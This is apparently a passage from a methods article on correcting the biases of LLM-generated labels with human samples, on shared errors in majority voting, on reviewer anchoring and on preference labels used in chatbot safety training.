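The older method is attractive because a builder can measure the two rates once and reuse them on other data. But if the false alarm rate on a second collection is 8%, the model will flag 12.1% of the comments, and correcting with the old rates will give 8.4% when the true share is still 5%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that reusing rates can reverse a comparison. Two LLM judges marked answers to biology questions from two models, and both judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Using one set of rates for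 both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that prediction-powered inference also has lower variance than the older method in large samples, so there is little reason to prefer the older method when a fresh human sample is available.

### How many items people should label

The human sample is the expensive part, so its size decides what the method saves. Suppose every item has the same chance p of going to a person. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate, multiplied by the number of items, is

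Var(H) − MSE + MSE ÷ p,

where Var(H) is the variance of the human labels and MSE is the mean squared gap between machine and human labels. For yes-or-no labels, a squared gap is 1 if the machine is wrong and 0 if it is right, so MSE is simply the machine's error rate. If people label everything, p is 1 and only Var(H) remains.

Each item costs p human labels plus one machine label. If r is the cost ratio, that comes to p + r, in units of one human label. Raising p buys less variance at a higher price per item, and the two effects balance at

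p = √(r × MSE ÷ (Var(H) − MSE)).

People should therefore label more of the items when machine labels are expensive or inaccurate. If MSE is more than about Var(H), the formula no longer applies and the builder should buy only human labels. (The exact limit is Var(H) ÷ (1 + r).)

Suppose a machine label costs 1/80 as much as a human label, close to the TikTok study's prices, and the label applies to half the items, so that Var(H) is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For a judge that is 85% accurate, MSE is 0.15 and p is √(0.0125 × 0.15 ÷ 0.10), or about 14%. The average cost per item is then 0.137 + 0.0125 = 0.149 times the price of a human label, and the variance is 0.10 + 0.15 ÷ 0.137 = 1.195. Cost times variance is 0.179, compared with 1 × 0.25 for human labels alone, so the mixture reaches the same precision for 29% less money.

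That is a small saving, given that machine labels cost an eightieth as much as human ones. Even if the machine labels were free, this judge could save only 40%, because the gap between its labels and human labels varies so much that estimating it takes a large human sample. A judge that is 95% accurate needs human labels on 5.6% of items and saves 70%. Once machine labels are cheap, improving the judge's accuracy saves far more than lowering its price.

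The formula needs values for MSE and Var(H), which the builder can estimate by having people and the machine both label an initial batch. *Cost estimates available*, a tutorial for the statistical software package glide, simulates this for a customer service chatbot that invents facts in 10% of conversations. An LLM judge costs 5 cents per conversation and a person costs $10. The builder spends about $1,500 of a $6,000 budget on an initial batch of 150 conversations and uses the results to calculate an optimal human-labeling rate of 9.3%. The rest of the budget pays for 4,669 more machine labels and 425 more human ones.

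The corrected estimate is 9.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.3% to 11.3%. An interval that narrow would require roughly 800 labels if only humans did the labelling, and $6,000 pays for only 600. Labelling every conversation by machine would have cost only $408, but this judge flags hallucinations in about 5% of conversations, so the estimate would have been too low despite its narrow confidence interval.

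### Sending people the items the machine finds hard

A builder who knows which items the machine tends to get wrong can spend less by sending those items to people more often. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the best probability of having a person label an item is proportional to the square root of the machine's expected squared error on it, up to a cut-off above which people label every item.

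Suppose the 85%-accurate judge is wrong on 1% of the easier half of the items and 29% of the harder half. The best policy has people check 3.5% of the easy items and 19% of the hard ones, and the saving rises from 29% to 50%. This resembles routing, but easy items still have some chance of a human check, and any error found among them gets a large weight. If the builder misjudges which items are easy, the estimate becomes more variable but remains unbiased.

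In practice, the gain depends on how well the machine's uncertainty predicts its errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in comparisons from the website Chatbot Arena. To get a typical error of five percentage points, their method needed about 40% of the budget that expensive labels alone would have required. But the expensive labels were majority votes of ten answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap ones came from a small model trained to imitate it, so the two probably agreed more than a person and a machine would. In another test, which used human labels of whether a question-answering system's answers were correct and supported by a source, choosing items by uncertainty was only slightly better than choosing them at random.

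### When harmful outputs are rare

Safety evaluations often count rare events. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that harmful outputs from a "safe" model are in many cases rare but would still occur at the scale at which companies deploy it.

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's outputs are harmful and an LLM judge labels 98% of outputs correctly. Var(H) is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 and MSE is 0.02. The gap between machine and human labels varies more than the human labels do, so the correction adds more noise than the machine labels remove, and the builder would do better to use the human labels alone. The same was true of the platform with 5% hateful comments. Its MSE was 0.0525 and its Var(H) was 0.0475, so counting the hateful comments in the human sample would have given a slightly more precise answer than correcting the machine's total.

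*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the machine labels a weight, λ:

estimate = λ × (machine average over all items) + (average of H − λG over the human sample).

The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, because the second term subtracts, on average, whatever the first term adds. Setting λ = 1 gives the original estimator, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. If λ is chosen to minimise the variance, the estimate is at least as precise in large samples as one from the human labels alone. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) notes that the best weight is closely related to the correlation between human and machine labels. If machine labels are free and plentiful, the tuned method reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction equal to the square of that correlation.

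The benefit of tuning therefore depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are harmful and a judge with 98% accuracy makes 200 mistakes. If it marks everything as harmless, its labels contain no information and the best weight is zero. If it misses 100 harmful outputs and flags 100 harmless ones, the correlation is 0.49 and the best weight is also about 0.49. The builder then needs 24% fewer human labels, or spends 14% less including the cost of the machine labels. If the judge catches all 200 harmful outputs but also flags 200 harmless ones, the correlation is 0.70 and the builder spends 37% less.

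| Share of items with the label | Judge | Saving without tuning | Saving with tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% accurate | 29% | 37% |
| 50% | 95% accurate | 70% | 71% |
| 2% | 98% accurate, finds no harmful outputs | none | none |
| 2% | 98% accurate, finds half of them | none | 14% |
| 2% | 98% accurate, finds all of them | none | 37% |

The table assumes a cost ratio of 1 to 80, the best sampling rate for each case and, in the first two rows, equal numbers of errors in each direction. It also assumes that the builder knows the best weight, λ. A sample of 500 outputs contains only about ten harmful ones, so the builder has to estimate λ from very few of the cases that matter.

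Measuring a 2% rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 human labels, which would cost $250 at the TikTok study's crowd rate. Using the last judge in the table would reduce the cost to about $157. For rare harms, a judge that flags too many items is much more useful than an equally accurate one that misses cases.

### Correcting a regression

Researchers often want to know how a label relates to another variable, for instance whether patients on a new antibiotic have more allergic reactions. Machine errors distort this kind of comparison most when they are more common in one group than in the other. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated three annotators and 10,000 patient records with a true treatment effect of 1.0.

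| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions among treated patients, 1% among the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions among treated patients, 30% among the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The second annotator makes the drug look safer than it is and the third makes it look more dangerous, although their accuracy is almost the same.

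The correction works the same way here as for an average. The researcher replaces each label with G + (H − G) ÷ π if a person labelled the record, or with G otherwise, and then runs the regression. With π = 0.1, a reaction that the machine missed becomes 0 + 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10, and a false alarm becomes 1 − 1 ÷ 0.1 = −9. These values make no sense for a single patient, but each corrected label equals the human label on average, so the slope is unbiased for all three annotators.

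Design-based supervised learning, which Naoki Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a step in which the researcher trains a small model on the human sample to predict the human label from the LLM's label and other known facts about the text. The researcher then uses this prediction in place of G. If the LLM tends to mistake religious advice for sexism, for example, the small model can learn to correct for that, which leaves smaller gaps between the predicted and human labels and gives a more precise slope. To prevent overfitting from biasing the estimate, the small model predicts labels only for texts it was not trained on.

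### LLM hacking

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (*Large Language Model Hacking*, 2025) measured how often uncorrected LLM labels lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. They had 18 LLMs label texts for 37 tasks from 21 published datasets, on topics such as political ideology, hate speech and humour, using at least five prompts per task. This produced 13 million labels.

They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. One was that British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test with the human labels and again with the LLM's. They counted the LLM's conclusion as wrong if its labels showed a significant difference that the human labels didn't, failed to show one that the human labels did, or showed one in the opposite direction.

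GPT-4o did best. When a hypothesis involved no real difference, it produced a false positive 26% of the time. When there was a real difference, it missed it 32% of the time and got the direction wrong 4% of the time. Weighting the two kinds of hypothesis equally gives an overall risk of error of 31%. The other large models did almost as well, but the smallest, with about a billion parameters, had a risk of 50%, close to the 53% for labels assigned at random. Even when GPT-4o correctly found a difference, its estimate of the size was off by 41% on average.

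The risk of a wrong conclusion varied from about 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on ideology and framing. On one task, even a highly accurate set-up, with an F1 score of 96, led to wrong conclusions for 16% of hypotheses. Errors were most common where the p-value was close to 0.05. Prompt style explained less than 1% of the variation in risk that Baumann and colleagues could account for.

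"Hacking" also covers deliberate abuse. A researcher who tried different models and prompts and reported only the most convenient combination could have produced a false significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, and reversed 68% of the real differences. With only the seven best models to choose from, the researcher could still have produced a false significant result for 70% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference.

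Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the accidental errors. Using 100 random human labels and no LLM produced false positives about 10% of the time. Adding the human labels to the LLM's without any correction raised that to 30–38%, because thousands of biased labels outweighed the few human ones. Design-based supervised learning reduced false positives considerably. A related method, confidence-driven inference, samples items by their predicted error and adjusts how much weight the machine labels get. It brought the false positive rate down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels.

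These corrections raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixtures. Much of that increase arises because the corrected estimates account for the uncertainty that comes with a small human sample. Suppose a label applies to 50% of one group and 40% of another, and people label 50 texts from each. The standard error of the difference is about 10 points, as large as the difference, so a test would detect it only 17% of the time. Using those human labels to correct a machine judge that is 85% accurate raises the detection rate to about 25%. An uncorrected test on 10,000 machine labels would nearly always find a significant difference, but it could also nearly always find one where none exists.

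More surprisingly, human labels alone did best overall once there were 1,000 of them, with a total risk of about 20%. In theory, a well-tuned correction should do at least as well. One likely reason it didn't is that Baumann and colleagues split tasks with many categories, such as 26 emotions or 48 political issues, into separate yes-or-no questions. Most of those categories are rare, which makes machine labels less helpful and weights harder to estimate.

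The 31% figure is also uncertain, because the human-labelled tests are themselves estimates and changing a few labels can move a p-value of 0.049 across the threshold. Baumann and colleagues checked for this and found their results largely stable. They also removed texts on which the annotators disagreed, so their reference labels are cleaner than most researchers would have.

### Whether newer models have solved the problem

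An obvious objection is that GPT-4o dates from 2024. Larger and more capable models did better in the study, and models have improved much since. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, repeat labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. All but the oldest LLM agreed with the three researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other, and the LLMs disagreed mostly on texts the researchers also disagreed on. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a disagreement between a human and a machine should not automatically count as the machine's error.

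This weakens the case for treating one person's labels as the truth that a correction should recover. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead. If 40% of texts clearly have a label and another 10% could be read either way, the share with that label lies between 40% and 50%. They use disagreement between LLMs to find the ambiguous texts cheaply, then correct that count with a random sample labelled by humans, as prediction-powered inference does.

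Models can be equally accurate and still lead to different conclusions. Yang and Wang found that models with more than 60% accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 difficult exam questions, disagreed with each other on 16–38% of the questions. They then used eight LLMs to rescore pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme in American schools. The human scores had given an effect of 0.44. The scores from all eight LLMs also showed a significant benefit, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The LLM whose scores correlated best with the human ones did not give the closest estimate. In a second study, on whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news, labels from some LLMs confirmed the original finding, while labels from others suggested the opposite.

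This evidence is becoming dated. By late 2026, 60% on MMLU-Pro is a low score, and the LLMs in the essay study included a 7-billion-parameter model. Higher accuracy also limits how often models can disagree, since two models that are each wrong on 5% of questions can disagree on at most 10%. But essays and news reports have no answer key, and a model labelling them can still lean consistently in one direction without this showing in its exam scores.

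Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tested 20 models, some as recent as Claude Opus 4.7, on two tasks where the true effect was zero. One was to estimate how many peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, had been written by AI. The other compared 100 pairs of food diaries. Some combinations of model and prompt produced a false effect of at least three percentage points, but about 73% of these effects disappeared when the researchers ran the same prompt on the next model released. They suggest publishing prompts and analysis in advance, then running them on a model that does not exist yet. Three points is a low threshold, however. A model that guessed at random on the food diaries would reach it about 31% of the time, so some of the effects that disappeared were probably due to chance.

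*Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) provides the best evidence for the objection. It used GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and the older Qwen3-32B to label three datasets. On reports of protests, regressions on the uncorrected LLM labels had typical errors of 3.4 to 4.1 percentage points. Every correction based on 450 human labels did worse, with errors of 4.1 to 5.4 points, and the human labels alone gave an error of 5.2. The LLMs' bias was smaller than the random variation in a sample of that size. On a dataset about opinion in news articles, however, Qwen3-32B's uncorrected labels gave errors of 12 to 17 points, and the best correction reduced the error to 10.

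Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that the 31% figure holds for current models. On some tasks, these models' raw labels now give better estimates than a few hundred human labels, but researchers need a human sample to identify those tasks.

### Probabilities instead of bare labels

Wang and Li mainly asked whether an LLM should report "60% hateful" or just "hateful". Suppose 60% of people would call an item hateful. If the machine label is 1, people will disagree with it 40% of the time, so the average squared gap is 0.40. If the label is 0.6, the gap is 0.4 when people choose "hateful" and −0.6 when they don't, so the average squared gap is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. At 98%, the two averages are almost equal, so reporting probabilities helps most on borderline items.

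When Wang and Li corrected estimates with a human sample, using the LLM's probabilities instead of its labels alone reduced the error in all nine combinations of dataset and LLM. Without a human sample, it did so in only five. With the sample, the error fell by 3% to 21% when the LLM's output was used directly in the correction, and by 0.6% to 4% when a small model adjusted the output first, as in design-based supervised learning. The second reduction was smaller because the small model had already captured some of the same information.

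Correcting probabilities instead of bare labels could decide whether the machine was worth using. On the protest reports, correcting bare labels directly gave errors of 5.2 to 5.4 points, slightly worse than ignoring the LLM, while correcting probabilities gave errors of 4.4 to 4.5 points. The LLMs supplied the probabilities in the same response as the labels, so using them added almost no cost. The probabilities don't have to be well calibrated for the estimate to be unbiased, because the human sample corrects them too.

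### True labels or preferences

People can often choose the better of two answers faster than they can produce the right one. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a budget between these two tasks when two models have each proposed a label. A person can supply the true label or, for less money, say which proposal is closer to it. If a true label costs five times as much as a preference, the same money buys either 200 true labels or 100 true labels and 500 preferences.

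The method starts with a small set of true labels and estimates how much each kind of judgement would reduce the variance for each item. It then sets the probabilities of buying a true label, a preference or nothing to minimise the variance within the budget. Whether preferences are worth buying depends on how much information they provide for their price.

Some true labels are always necessary. Suppose two models rate a request's politeness at 0.8 and 0.9, and a person says that 0.8 is closer. This shows only that the true score is below 0.85, so it could be 0.8 or 0.1. Dong and colleagues prove that without a substantial share of true labels, the estimate may never converge to the right value, however many such comparisons the builder buys.

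With yes-or-no labels, a preference between the two models' answers reveals the true label only when the models disagree, because one of them must then be right. In that case, the preference costs less than asking for the label directly. When the models agree, there is nothing to choose between, so a builder who spent the whole budget on preferences would never find the errors that the models share.

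Dong and colleagues tested the method on a collection of online requests that people had rated for politeness, to measure how politeness relates to hedging phrases such as "I think". GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 generated the proposed scores, and the method gave more precise estimates than simpler ways of spending the same budget. But Dong and colleagues used the human ratings to work out which model's score was closer, instead of asking annotators to choose, so every preference was correct by construction. Real annotators make mistakes, especially when two scores are nearly equal, so a builder should measure their error rate before relying on the savings.

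## Whether agreement shows that a label is right

The corrections in the last section all require people to label a random sample from scratch, so builders often look for something cheaper. They may ask several models and keep the majority label, or show a person the machine's label and ask for approval. They then rely on agreement instead of a fresh human label. Agreement is good evidence that a label is right only if the other models or the person would probably have disagreed with a wrong one.

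### Three annotators and a majority vote

Two annotators' errors are independent if, among items with the same true label, one annotator is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the other is. Suppose three annotators each label 80% of comments correctly as sexist or not. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of comments and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. With fifteen such annotators, the majority would be right on 99.6%. If the three always err together, the majority is right on 80%, the same as a single annotator.

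In many cases, annotators share some errors and make others independently. Suppose that all three annotators get the same one comment in ten wrong because they mistake religious advice for sexism, and that their other errors are independent.

| Errors of three annotators, each 80% accurate | Majority is right | All three agree | Unanimous labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 89.6% | 52% | 98.5% |
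| Shared on one comment in ten, otherwise independent | 86.9% | 73% | 86.2% |
| Always shared by all three | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Always shared by exactly two | 70% | 70% | 100% |

In the second row, the annotators agree more often than independent annotators would, but 14% of their unanimous labels are wrong, compared with 1.5% if they were independent. Adding more annotators who make the same mistake about religious advice could never raise the majority's accuracy above 90%. The last row is contrived, but it shows that a majority vote can be less accurate than every individual voter.

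### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes in the multiple-choice answers of 71 LLMs on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 LLMs on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers counted how often a pair chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. The average was 60% on Helm, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%, and 42% on Hugging Face, where it would give 13%.

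Models shared more of their wrong answers when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, whichever company made them. According to the regression that Kim and colleagues fitted to the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, and this rises to about 74% when each model is one standard deviation more accurate. Choosing the best model from each of three companies therefore gives less variety in errors than a builder might hope.

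The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates the problem. People who write exam questions include tempting wrong answers, and human candidates would also tend to choose the same ones. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error, and this would affect accurate models most because they make few other errors. The measure also leaves out how often two models fail on the same question. For yes-or-no labels, only that frequency matters, since two wrong answers are always the same.

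Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested majority voting with 15 models and 305 four-option questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. The majority vote scored 84.3%, lower than four of the individual models. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. Some of the hardest questions were about an official resolution that the prompt did not include, which explains a few of these shared errors.

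Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, but that depends on the comparison. The 15 models averaged 74.6%, so the vote was almost ten points better than a typical model. It was still far below the 98% or so that 15 models of that quality would have reached with independent errors. Shared errors may not account for the whole shortfall against Gemini, because the weakest model, at 57.7%, had the same vote as the strongest. (At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the researchers take as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. Fifteen random guessers would manage 98.7%.)

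Shared errors also affect scores on a scale. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. All three models erred in the same direction on 63.4% of the assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. They pulled marks towards the middle of the scale, giving the weakest work nearly 12 points too many and first-class work nearly 12 too few. A weighted average of the three was no more accurate than the best single model at any of the universities. The models agreed with each other most at the university where they were least accurate.

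Some of this overlap must come from the human marks. If a lecturer marked an essay too harshly, all three models will seem too generous. Earlier studies of British psychology degrees found correlations as low as 0.47 between first and second markers' marks.

A single bad model can also make a small majority vote worse. In *IFRS Compliance Verification*, three LLMs judged whether passages from company reports complied with accounting rules. On the 8,837 passages where they disagreed, GPT-4.1 answered "not complied" 95.5% of the time. The majority vote had an F1 score of 67.1, while the best single model scored 71.3.

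### Estimating reliability from the votes alone

The obvious remedy is to give better annotators more weight. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to do this in 1979 that needs no reference labels. It starts from the majority labels and alternates between two steps:

1. Treat the current labels as correct, and estimate how often each annotator gives each answer when the label is "sexist" and when it is "not sexist".
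2. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each label, so that votes from reliable annotators count for more.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. If an annotator is right with probability p on both kinds of item, a vote multiplies the odds of the label it favours by

p ÷ (1 − p).

A vote from a 90%-accurate annotator multiplies the odds that the chosen label is right by 9, and a vote from a 60%-accurate annotator multiplies them by 1.5. If two of the weaker annotators disagree with the stronger one, the odds favour the stronger annotator's label by 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1, provided both labels were equally likely before the votes.

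The method infers reliability from agreement, so it fails when annotators agree for reasons other than being right. Suppose A and B are the same model under two names, with 70% accuracy, while C is independent and 90% accurate. A and B always agree, so their label is always the majority label, and C matches it on only 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of items. The method therefore rates A and B as perfect and C as poor. It assigns near certainty to labels that are 70% accurate, even though C's labels are 90% accurate.

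Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) show in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that knowing each annotator's true error rates doesn't solve the problem. In their example, two LLMs usually give the same answer and a third tends to differ from both. On one item the similar pair disagrees, and the third LLM votes "yes" with one of them. Combining the correct individual rates as if the errors were independent gives "yes" a probability of 97%. The true probability is 4%, because this combination of votes is 25 times rarer when the answer is yes than when it is no. The researchers chose the numbers to produce a reversal, and this combination of votes would occur on only about one item in 400.

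Balasubramanian and colleagues' alternative adds a term for each pair of LLMs, so it can give less weight to votes that usually agree. It learns these terms from unlabelled items. With six LLMs judging whether comments were toxic, it was 79% accurate, compared with 72% for a weighted vote that assumed independence and 69% for a plain majority. It also did better on two other tasks. But the method uses only the votes, and if all six LLMs mistake religious advice for sexism, their votes are the same as if the advice really were sexist.

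With few annotators, there may be too little information even to weight their votes. On the accounting passages, the Dawid–Skene method gave the same F1 score as the majority vote, and the best of eleven methods that used no human labels reached 72.2. A classifier trained on human labels, which also used the text of the passage, reached 81.7. Most of its advantage came from the text, since it reached only 72.7 with the LLMs' probabilities alone. Different LLMs were reliable on different kinds of passage.

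### Ten answers from one model

A dataset builder can ask one LLM the same question ten times and combine the answers. This averages out random variation but not a consistent bias, because the model's training, the prompt and the item are the same each time.

Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much the extra runs are worth. Seven open models judged whether an answer to a reasoning question matched the reference answer, ten times per item and with three different prompts. If ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same item, among items with the same true label, then N runs carry as much information as

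N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. On the dataset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten runs were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. At a ρ of 0.7, a thousand runs would be worth only 1.4.

A statistical model of the Dawid–Skene type treated the runs as independent, and so treated the LLMs' consistency as evidence of accuracy. It underestimated the LLMs' total error rate in all 42 combinations of LLM, prompt and dataset. Its 95% intervals for the rate at which the LLMs accepted wrong answers never contained the value calculated from human labels. Zhang and Martinez corrected much of this by adding a parameter for the correlation between runs, which takes at least five runs per item to estimate reliably. Their version still did badly when an LLM could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Where the LLM did better than chance,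 adding human labels for a tenth of the items cut the typical error in the estimated share of right answers from 12 percentage points to 3. But the researchers chose those items so that their share of right answers matched the true share, so a random tenth would have helped less.

The largest of these LLMs had 32 billion parameters, but more capable ones can be just as consistent. When Corsi and colleagues had their three models mark 165 assignments five times each, with the sampling randomness set to zero, the marks hardly changed. A confidence score based on how often a model repeats its answer is therefore likely to be high for some wrong labels.

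### What voting is good for

Voting is still useful to a builder who has no reference labels and so doesn't know which model is best. The best model can also change from one collection to the next. Each of the three models that marked the psychology assignments was the best at one university or on one measure, while their average was close to the best everywhere.

Voting can also cost much less than running every model on every item. The method in *Cost-aware LLM-based Online Dataset Annotation* (Elumar, Tekin and Yağan, 2025) picks a group of models for each item. It cautiously estimates each model's chance of being right from similar items it has already labelled, then uses the independence calculation to find the cheapest group whose vote should be accurate enough. If the builder requires 88% accuracy and three cheap models each have an estimated accuracy of 80%, the calculation gives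 89.6%, so the method uses only those three.

On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, this method was more accurate than a vote of all the models and cost about 40% less. On film reviews, it halved the cost and reduced accuracy by 0.17%. The savings are real, because the benchmarks have answer keys to check accuracy against. We would also expect such savings if the later votes mostly repeat the earlier ones.

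The builder shouldn't rely on the 88%, though. Elumar and colleagues acknowledge that they assume independence. The method also has no true labels, so it rates each model by how often it matched earlier votes. A model that shares the majority's mistakes is therefore rated highly.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If two models give different labels to an item with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, and a person can decide the right label. The accounting researchers sent people only the 44% of passages on which their three LLMs disagreed. But nobody checked the other 11,161 labels. If these had the 14% error rate from the second row of the table, about 1,500 of them would be wrong. If people had checked a random 300 of them and found no mistakes, the researchers could have said with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 1%.

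### Asking a person to approve the label

Human review seems safer than a vote among models, because people's mistakes should have different causes from the models' mistakes. That advantage shrinks if reviewers see the machine's answer first, because people tend to stay close to the first answer they are shown, which psychologists call anchoring.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured the effect with 410 crowd workers and over 7,000 annotations. In the main task, workers labelled 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic, using 20 possible labels such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each quote. One group saw only the quotes. The second also saw a list of labels suggested by GPT-4, the third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and the fourth saw the suggested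 labels already highlighted on the form.

A label counted as the crowd's choice if at least three of the five people picked it. Without suggestions, the crowd chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, it chose 81–87% of them, and the note about AI did not make people less likely to choose them. The share of choices that were unanimous rose from 8% to 28–38%, and was highest when the labels were already highlighted.

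GPT-4's suggestions saved no time. People spent 66 to 79 seconds on a quote with suggestions and 54 seconds without, although those with suggestions also had to rate them. But people who had suggestions felt more confident. The finished dataset also changed, with the label "basing decisions on data" going from 4 quotes to 19, which made a rare reason for getting vaccinated look common.

At least some of the movement towards the model's suggestions was not towards the right answer. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the experiment with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1 70B. The F1 score between each group's labels and those of the model that helped it was 79, compared with 62 between the two models' labels. People reading the same quotes had therefore moved towards two different sets of labels. Some suggestions may still have reminded people of labels they had overlooked, which is easy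 to do with 20 to choose from. The experiment has no expert reference to rule this out.

Crowd workers on a subjective task may be unusually easy to sway. Agreement among the unaided workers was only poor to moderate, and specialists might have rejected more of the suggestions.

### Scoring a model on labels it suggested

Approved labels are especially misleading when used to test the model that suggested them. GPT-4's labels had an average F1 score of 47 when measured against those of the unaided crowd, but 79 when measured against those of people who had seen its suggestions. For one label, about trust in community organisations, the score rose from 28 to 82.

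This can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose an LLM labels 1,000 comments as sexist or not and gets 200 wrong. Reviewers correct 80 of the mistakes and approve the other 120. The dataset is now 88% accurate, which may be an acceptable improvement for training. But if it is used as a test set, the LLM scores 92%, because 920 of its labels are unchanged. Another model that is 90% accurate and errs independently would score about 80%, because it would label most of the 120 wrongly approved comments correctly and be marked wrong for them.

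Anchoring also makes audit samples less reliable. The platform in the earlier example reported that 9.25% of comments were hateful, and its human-labeled sample showed that this was 4.25 points too high. If the annotators had seen the machine's labels and corrected only half of each kind of mistake, the measured gap would have been about 2.1 points. The corrected estimate would then have been 7.1% instead of 5%, and a larger sample would not have fixed the error.

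### Labelling first and comparing afterwards

Hiding the machine's labels altogether would be a waste, because people miss things. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the language-learning company Duolingo labels short texts by who could plausibly be speaking, for example a child, a parent or a vegetarian. For eight of the nine labels, a later review upheld more than 90% of the cases in which the company's annotators had assigned the label in routine work. But the annotators had often found only about half of the texts to which a label applied, and an LLM caught some of those they missed. One was the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests a vegetarian speaker.

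The review used revised guidelines and a sample chosen to include many disagreements between people and the LLM, both of which make the omissions look more common than they were in the whole collection. The LLMs also made mistakes that people had to catch, such as labelling a speaker as a parent because the text mentioned someone's mother.

Gao and colleagues use the LLM as a second opinion but avoid anchoring by having annotators label each text before they see any model output. A senior expert then reviews some of the texts on which the annotator and the LLM disagree, along with a random selection, and keeps the annotator's label unless there is clear evidence against it. The accounting researchers' analysts likewise labelled the disputed passages without seeing the LLMs' answers or each other's.

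This order need not cost much more than approval. At the TikTok study's price of 8.3 cents per label, people can label 1,000 comments from scratch for $83. GPT-5.2 disagreed with the crowd on about 16% of comments in that study, so a second look at each disagreement would add about $13. Having people approve the machine's labels instead would save little if reviewers are no faster than annotators, as in the vaccination study.

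The second look can reintroduce some anchoring, because a reviewer who learns that the machine's label differs may defer to it. A builder can reduce this by giving a third person both labels without saying which came from the machine. Comparing labels also cannot find mistakes that the first annotator and the machine share, for instance because both followed the same unclear guideline. To look for those, the builder has to send a small random sample of the agreed items to someone who knows the subject better and has seen neither label.

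## Machine labels in the safety training of AI models

An unchecked label error can do more damage in a chatbot's safety training than in an ordinary dataset. A classifier trained on faulty labels repeats the error on similar items, but safety training pushes a chatbot towards whatever answers the labels favour, so an error in a few labels can affect many answers.

### From preference labels to a trained chatbot

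Most of this training starts from preference labels, each of which records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi network. Answer A explains why that is illegal, answer B names a hacking app, and the label is "A". A developer collects many thousands of these labels and uses them to train a reward model, which reads a prompt with an answer and gives the answer a score. Only the difference between two scores means anything. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns it into a probability:

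P(labeller prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

When A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a labeller chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 95% if A leads by three. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. If labellers choose A over B 60% of the time, the best-fitting lead is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41 points.

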